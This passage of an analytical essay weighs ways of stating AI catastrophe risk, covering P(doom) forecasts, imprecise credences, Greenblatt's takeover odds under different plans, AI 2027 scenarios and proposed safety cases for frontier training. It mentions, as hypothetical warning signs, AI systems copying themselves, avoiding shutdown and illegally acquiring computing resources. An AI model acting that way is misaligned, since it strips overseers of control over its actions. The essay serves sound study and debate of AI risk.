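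Even if the experts were completely right about the speed of AI progress, most of the disagreement about 2100 would remain, because superforecasters thought extinction unlikely even if AGI existed by 2070. That remaining disagreement is about what AGI would do, which benchmark scores don't show. More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

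### Unknown does not mean low

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify a figure. They conclude that governments should choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes complained that they were treating an unknowable risk as though it were very low. A reader of their essay asked why governments should not choose policies that also help if the risk is high, and added that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

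Their reason for treating the two sides differently, given in a footnote, is that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Many people would accept that as a political principle, but it only determines who has to justify a policy, and the risk could still be 10% whoever that is.

Byrnes also objected that they discussed only biases that would make estimates too high. They suggest, for instance, that people who already worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. titotal lists biases in both directions. Someone trying to sound humble might give a 5% chance to a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Others may guess too low because they assume that the future will be like the present, or because the subject frightens them and they avoid it.

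The logarithmic score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability that follows from their beliefs, so one of the upward biases that Narayanan and Kapoor describe isn't really a bias. They argue that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range, because the score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Their probability for the event is the average of the two, about 0.5%, which is high compared with one in a million but correct for someone with those beliefs.

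Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that the two critics were making forecasts themselves. She wants to know how much they think restrictions would increase the risk, and which range they mean when they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". They also use a number when it helps their argument, remarking that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism.

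Decisions imply probabilities, but only roughly. A government that refuses to spend £1 billion to prevent a loss of £10 trillion is acting as though the chance of the loss is below 0.01%, unless it has another reason to refuse, such as being unable to justify the cost to taxpayers. It only has to decide whether the risk is above or below 0.01%, so it doesn't have to choose between 5% and 30%.

Hickman also thinks that governments can learn from watching a forecast change. Metaculus's combined forecast for a Russian invasion of Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this example, because the question had an answer within weeks. Her other example, nuclear escalation, is harder for them to answer,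 because it has almost no precedent, yet a government at war with a nuclear power still has to judge whether its next step makes escalation more likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods along with their figures, and they praise the persuasion tournament for doing so. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' combined numbers. By this standard, a P(doom) could be useful to a government if someone volunteered it with a full explanation, but not if it came from a questionnaire without one.

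### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very low estimates have a special problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out with a short formula. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance assuming that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability you want is

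P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

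These are the same two figures that Yudkowsky objected to in the talk about the accelerator. Ord and colleagues found some numerical support for the first. One analysis estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of statistical results. The second figure, the risk if the argument fails, has no such support.

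Doubt about an argument can also leave the estimate unchanged or lower it. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, one of a billion players in a lottery. The lottery might be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance is still one in a billion. If an argument implies that catastrophe is nearly certain, doubt about it lowers the estimate. Suppose three people each give their own argument a 20% chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 10% if it were.

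| | Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptic | 0.01% | 2% |
| Moderate | 10% | 10% |
| Pessimist | 99% | 81% |

The sceptic's risk estimate has risen 200-fold, which counts against confidently dismissing the danger. But almost all of the new figure comes from multiplying two guesses, 20% and 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that a model can't be used to estimate its own chance of being wrong. Having several arguments for the same conclusion helps only if they are independent, because they are then less likely to all be wrong.

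### Giving a range

If a probability is mostly guesswork, giving a range might be more honest than giving a single number. Philosophers call such a range an imprecise credence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems silly, and a range like 10–80% seems about right.

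Elga quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who argued in 2005 that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would give a range, because the evidence doesn't favour any one number. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's, which was about the limits of human minds. If Joyce is right, someone who insists on a single P(doom) is asking for more precision than the evidence supports.

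The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes how beliefs held as ranges of probability are supposed to change with evidence. You can picture your mind as a committee whose members each have an exact probability. Every member updates on the evidence in the usual way, and your new range runs from the lowest member's probability to the highest. But if the members start with every probability between 0% and 100%, the range never narrows, because some of them always start so close to 0% or 100% that the evidence barely moves them.

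Elga objects that having a range of probabilities instead of an exact one can permit foolish decisions. Someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other, on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A costs you $10 if it rains and pays $15 if it doesn't. Bet B pays $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. Anyone with an exact probability will take at least one, because A is a good bet if the chance of rain is below 60% and B is a good bet if it is above 40%. But if your credence is 10–80%, each bet is good at some probabilities in that range and bad at others. The natural conclusion is that you may refuse either bet, and therefore both, giving up the guaranteed $5.

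You could avoid this by always betting as if the probability were the middle of your range, here 45%. But then you would pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and Elga thinks evidence too vague to support an exact probability is also too vague to support an exact price. In a later correction, he adds that this rule is worse than he had realised, because it can lead people to bet in ways that nobody with exact probabilities would. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended ranges, accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets.

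Ranges cause less trouble when the threshold for acting lies outside them. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1–50% can support any precaution that is worth taking if the risk is above 0.01%. To decide whether to support one that is only worth taking if the risk is above 20%, they need some way to choose within the range.

Ranges are also harder to check than single numbers. A good scoring rule gives people their best expected score only if they report what they believe. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no rule can do this for ranges. So someone who moves from "10%" to "1–50%" to be more honest also makes that honesty harder to reward. Carr (2019) defends a compromise in which people keep exact credences but can be uncertain which credence their evidence supports. A researcher could then say "about 10%, but I'm not sure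 my evidence supports that."

### Evidence that fits both sides

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a LessWrong essay, argues that learning more about AI may not narrow people's ranges, or even those of an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. The author calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework would give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical, because astronomers keep collecting data that bear directly on it. The author thinks P(doom) isn't, because AI progress so far is what both optimists and pessimists would expect.

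The olympiad medal favoured Yudkowsky only because he had given it a higher probability than Christiano had. If two theories predict the evidence equally well, the evidence gives nobody a reason to change their mind about which is right. New evidence can even increase disagreement. If an AI found a large number of security flaws, a pessimist might conclude that its abilities were growing faster than humans' ability to control it, while an optimist might expect the scare to produce better regulation.

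The author sees a second difficulty in the phrase "permanent loss of humanity's potential". No observation can confirm that a loss is permanent, because humanity could still recover later. Any practical test for permanence will therefore misclassify some futures. The problem doesn't arise if doom is defined as extinction by a certain date.

One critic argued that the inhabitants of a planet never hit by a meteor could still use physics to predict the result if they saw an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them. The critic thinks the same is true of AI, because the everyday world is full of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics that an ideal reasoner could use to determine whether AI would cause a catastrophe. The author replied that the inhabitants know how collisions work, whereas people disagree about the mechanism by which AI would or wouldn't cause a catastrophe,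 and that extra computing power can't supply the evidence needed to choose between their theories.

Both are partly right. The essay's mathematics shows what follows if the evidence fits both theories equally well, but can't show that it does. The author's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't settle the question is hard to believe, since many pessimists expect disaster soon after somebody builds superintelligence. But that evidence would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build it.

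To get evidence sooner, the essay's second half recommends that rivals agree in advance on a warning sign, such as an AI illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources, and on which way it should shift their views. The best convergent crux in the 2023 adversarial collaboration comes close to this. Blake and Yael would both worry more if evaluators found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but on average the answer would barely narrow the gap between them.

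## Other ways to state a disagreement

Two people can argue about AI without comparing their P(doom)s if they agree on a warning sign. Critics of the term have proposed other substitutes, some of which use different numbers and some of which use none. Hardly anyone has tested these substitutes on people who disagree about AI, so most are supported only by argument and a few examples.

### The minimum policy

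Yudkowsky would rather ask people for "the minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction than for their P(doom). "Nothing" is an acceptable answer. Someone who says "a permanent worldwide halt" presumably thinks alignment is very hard, which you couldn't infer from a P(doom) of 60%.

One commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* believed nobody could reliably align a superintelligence. If AGI needed far more computing power than today's models, they would want a permanent global halt, enforced by a treaty between China and the US. If somebody could build it for under $50 million by adapting existing models, they thought perhaps no policy would be enough. Their hopes therefore depended on how expensive AGI would be to build.

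One commenter objected that the question didn't make clear whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that would leave a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction. A second found this objection pedantic, because nobody who is asked how to fix a door replies that a new hinge has a certain probability of fixing it. A third answered that doors are much easier to predict than the future, and gave the example of asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years.

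The complaint about probability is a good one, because two people who agree about everything to do with AI will name different policies if one would accept a 10% risk and the other only 1%. The question therefore needs to include a threshold. One commenter remembered Yudkowsky saying he would take any solution that brought the probability of doom down to 50%, but couldn't find the source. Another suggested defining the threshold in words, as a policy after which preventing extinction from AI would no longer be civilisation's top priority. That avoids percentages, but the answer then depends on how bad the world's other problems are.

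The question also leaves open who would act. It could mean a United Nations treaty, a rule from US regulators, or leaders of the top laboratories changing their minds. And people base their policy views, like their P(doom), on their beliefs about how AI will develop, so two people could want the same halt for unrelated reasons. The commenter who raised these points thought the question might help to build coalitions but not to understand what is going on. Another commenter's experience fits this. They had been arguing with someone about free speech and getting nowhere, but the two quickly reached agreement once they started discussing specific features for social media. This is only one anecdote, and the two people agreed about what to do but may still have disagreed about free speech.

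AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is in effect a very long answer to a question like Yudkowsky's. It describes "Plan A", which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, the US and China would take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and put them in data centres that each side could inspect. They would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. AIs at that level would spend years working on alignment before anyone built superintelligence.

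The plan makes clear who acts and gives reasons for each step. For example, it doesn't recommend waiting fifty years, because the treaty might collapse and a country that had hidden the other 1.5% of chips might develop a decisive weapon after a decade or more. But explaining all this takes a year-by-year story and more than a dozen supplements, so comparing the plan with a rival takes a lot of work.

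*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests, as a shortcut, listing the conditions each plan needs and favouring the plans that need the fewest. This is a good way to find holes in a plan, but choosing between plans soon requires probabilities again, because a plan with fewer conditions can be less likely to work. For example, a plan that needs one condition with a 10% chance is worse than a plan that needs three independent conditions with an 80% chance each, which has a 51% chance of working.

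### Ranges and conditional estimates

A smaller change is to give a range, which, unlike "probably not", still uses units that everyone shares. The person who posted Yudkowsky's complaint thinks most people should say "somewhere between X and Y%", because nobody should claim more precision than their calibration supports. This opinion fits the tournament finding that most forecasters lose little accuracy when their answers are rounded to a few categories.

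A researcher who gives a range may mean that their credence is itself imprecise, or only that their answer changes from day to day, and the listener can't tell which. Someone who says "10–90%" might have no idea how likely disaster is, or might think it is either very unlikely or nearly certain, depending on a single fact. Ranges are also harder to compare than single numbers. If one researcher says 5–30% and another says 20–60%, they may disagree, or the second may just be less sure.

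Conditional estimates are more informative. The same post recommends separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the overall risk. The conditional risk depends mostly on how hard alignment is, while the overall risk also depends on how competently humanity responds. A commenter objected that developers will have different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence, so the conditional estimate could be far higher than the real risk, and people would keep quoting it without the condition.

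In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes five levels of effort the world might make in response to the risk and estimates the chance of an AI takeover under each. The table shows three of these levels.

| How hard the world tries | Chance of AI takeover |
| --- | --- |
| Strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown (his Plan A) | 7% |
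| About ten people in each company working on safety measures (Plan D) | 45% |
| Almost no dedicated effort (Plan E) | 75% |

These figures show what Greenblatt thinks effort can achieve, which a single P(doom) would hide, but they don't determine what people should do. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on improving the middling and poor scenarios, Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the drop from 45% to 7% as a measure of what political will could achieve. Both conclusions are compatible with the table because it omits how likely each level of effort is and how much anyone could do to change that.

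Two people's conditional estimates are comparable only if they use the same condition. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if his group's Plan A happens, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox. That is about twice Greenblatt's 7%, but they have different agreements in mind and are estimating different events, so they may not disagree. Fixing this requires more estimates. Asking about three levels of alignment difficulty under each of Greenblatt's five plans would take 15, and people would probably make some of them up.

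Another suggestion is to ask for a crux without asking for odds: "Don't tell me what it is. What would change your p(doom)?" Someone at 5% and someone at 80% can name the same experiment, which gives them something to discuss. But the answers don't fall on a scale, so they don't show how far apart people are. People may also be wrong about what would change their estimates. Several people in the 2023 adversarial collaboration changed theirs for reasons they had said would barely matter.

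### Scenarios

A scenario focuses on causes and lays them out in order, so readers can point to the exact step they find implausible. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company whose AI systems speed up its own research. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded the finished draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say that writing everything out made them notice questions and connections they had missed.

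A detailed story about the future is unlikely to come true as a whole, even if each part looks plausible, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. Readers may also mistake the story for a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to theirs to clarify that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were later.

Scenarios are easier to check against events than a P(doom) is. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the group's scenario with what had happened and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on one coding test was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Giving every prediction equal weight raises the overall pace to 75%. An outside scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker*, listed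 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track after about a year.

By November 2026, AI seemed to be speeding up AI progress earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. They calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. The group's own mathematical forecasts, made less than three months earlier, had given this less than a 4% chance even with the most aggressive settings. The scenario came closer than the forecasts, but it is hard to know how much credit it deserves because it included no estimate of its own likelihood.

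This grading doesn't show whether AI will cause a catastrophe. *AI 2027* has two endings, a race and a more hopeful slowdown, which branch from roughly the same premises. Its predictions for 2025 fit both endings equally well.

Two people's scenarios are also hard to compare, because they can differ in everything at once. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios, including one in which AI capabilities stop improving. Researchers could all respond to the same five and see where they differ, but the obvious way to do that is to ask how likely each scenario is, which is asking for probabilities again.

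### Charts and interviews

Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 survey of safety researchers, tried a compromise in 2023 with a chart that records a person's views on many dimensions. Readers can compare people one question at a time, so two researchers with the same overall figure can find out that they disagree about something else. The chart does not give a single ranking of people from least to most worried.

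According to the post about Yudkowsky's complaint, the chart is too complex for a regular measure of opinion, which has room for only a couple of questions, but could work in an occasional survey that takes some effort. One commenter similarly thought P(doom) had spread because it fits into a tweet or a shouted conversation at a party. If so, it will be hard to replace with better formats in those settings, but research discussions don't have to be that short.

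Interviews let researchers explain their disagreements in their own words. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 AI safety experts to find out which views were widely shared, contested or fringe. Many of these views had never been written down and had come up only in lunchtime conversations. Interviewees can also explain why a question makes no sense, which they can't do when a form accepts only a percentage. But 17 people are too few to show how common a view is, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers express the same opinion.

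### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing to train their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

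The Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety rules for AI training"). The case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A different employee then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately, and the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company should be ready to pause the affected training runs.

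Researchers can instead state a disagreement by naming the specific problem they see. A training team can work on "the model could get out through this part of the network" but can't do anything with "I'm at 20%". A researcher with a P(doom) of 1% and one with 80% could also agree that the evidence that a particular system is safe isn't good enough, and stop the run without settling their larger dispute.

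But a safety case covers one system in one company, so Erik, who fears competition between laboratories, could accept every safety case he read and still expect a catastrophe. Two companies' cases are comparable only if they make the same claims to the same standard. Any claim that a system is "safe enough" also needs a threshold, which in the nuclear industry is a number. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because AI systems become complex in new ways as they grow more capable. The people who write the dissents also work for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent accidents.

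### One dispute in three formats

A LessWrong debate about *AI 2040* shows how much the format matters. A commenter who thought Plan A was inadequate argued with one of its authors.

The commenter gives a 98% chance of extinction or the loss of any real human control over the future. Kokotajlo gave 65% when he reviewed Carlsmith's argument. From the numbers alone, they look like two very worried people who differ in degree and would probably support the same policies.

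The disagreement looks different when it is stated in conditional probabilities. The commenter gave 98% on the assumption that the major laboratories carry on much as they have so far. Kokotajlo puts the risk under Plan A at about 15%, while the commenter thinks that regulating the research but letting it continue would hardly lower the risk. They may be 80 percentage points apart on the risk under the plan.

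An overall P(doom) would mostly hide this gap, as it did with Anna and Ben's disagreement over regulation. The plan, or something like it, has only a 5–20% chance of happening by its authors' estimate, so the risk under the plan has little effect on the total.

A causal account explains why they disagree. The commenter expects researchers to discover a learning algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. Inspecting giant data centres wouldn't prevent that, and Plan A would require developers to make their ideas public. The commenter would rather limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance and make spreading it a crime. The plan's author replied that secrecy would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The commenter saw little value in informing the public this way, because people who still dismiss the danger have already ignored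 plenty of evidence.

One other participant, who admitted to having only skimmed Plan A, pointed out that it does include serious attempts to slow the discovery of better algorithms. Another estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make a breakthrough on modest hardware much less likely. Researchers can study how much this progress depends on computing power, but nobody would have arrived at that question from the 98% or the 15%.

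The causal account doesn't show how much each point matters, so the participants went back to numbers. One of them asked whether the commenter would have much more hope if only the American and Chinese governments had the efficient algorithm, since otherwise secrecy might not be worth its drawbacks. The commenter said this would be better than everyone having it, but still gave a 95% chance of human extinction within three years, and added that the main benefit of secrecy would be to delay the discovery. By then the participants knew which event the 95% referred to, under which conditions, and why the commenter believed it.
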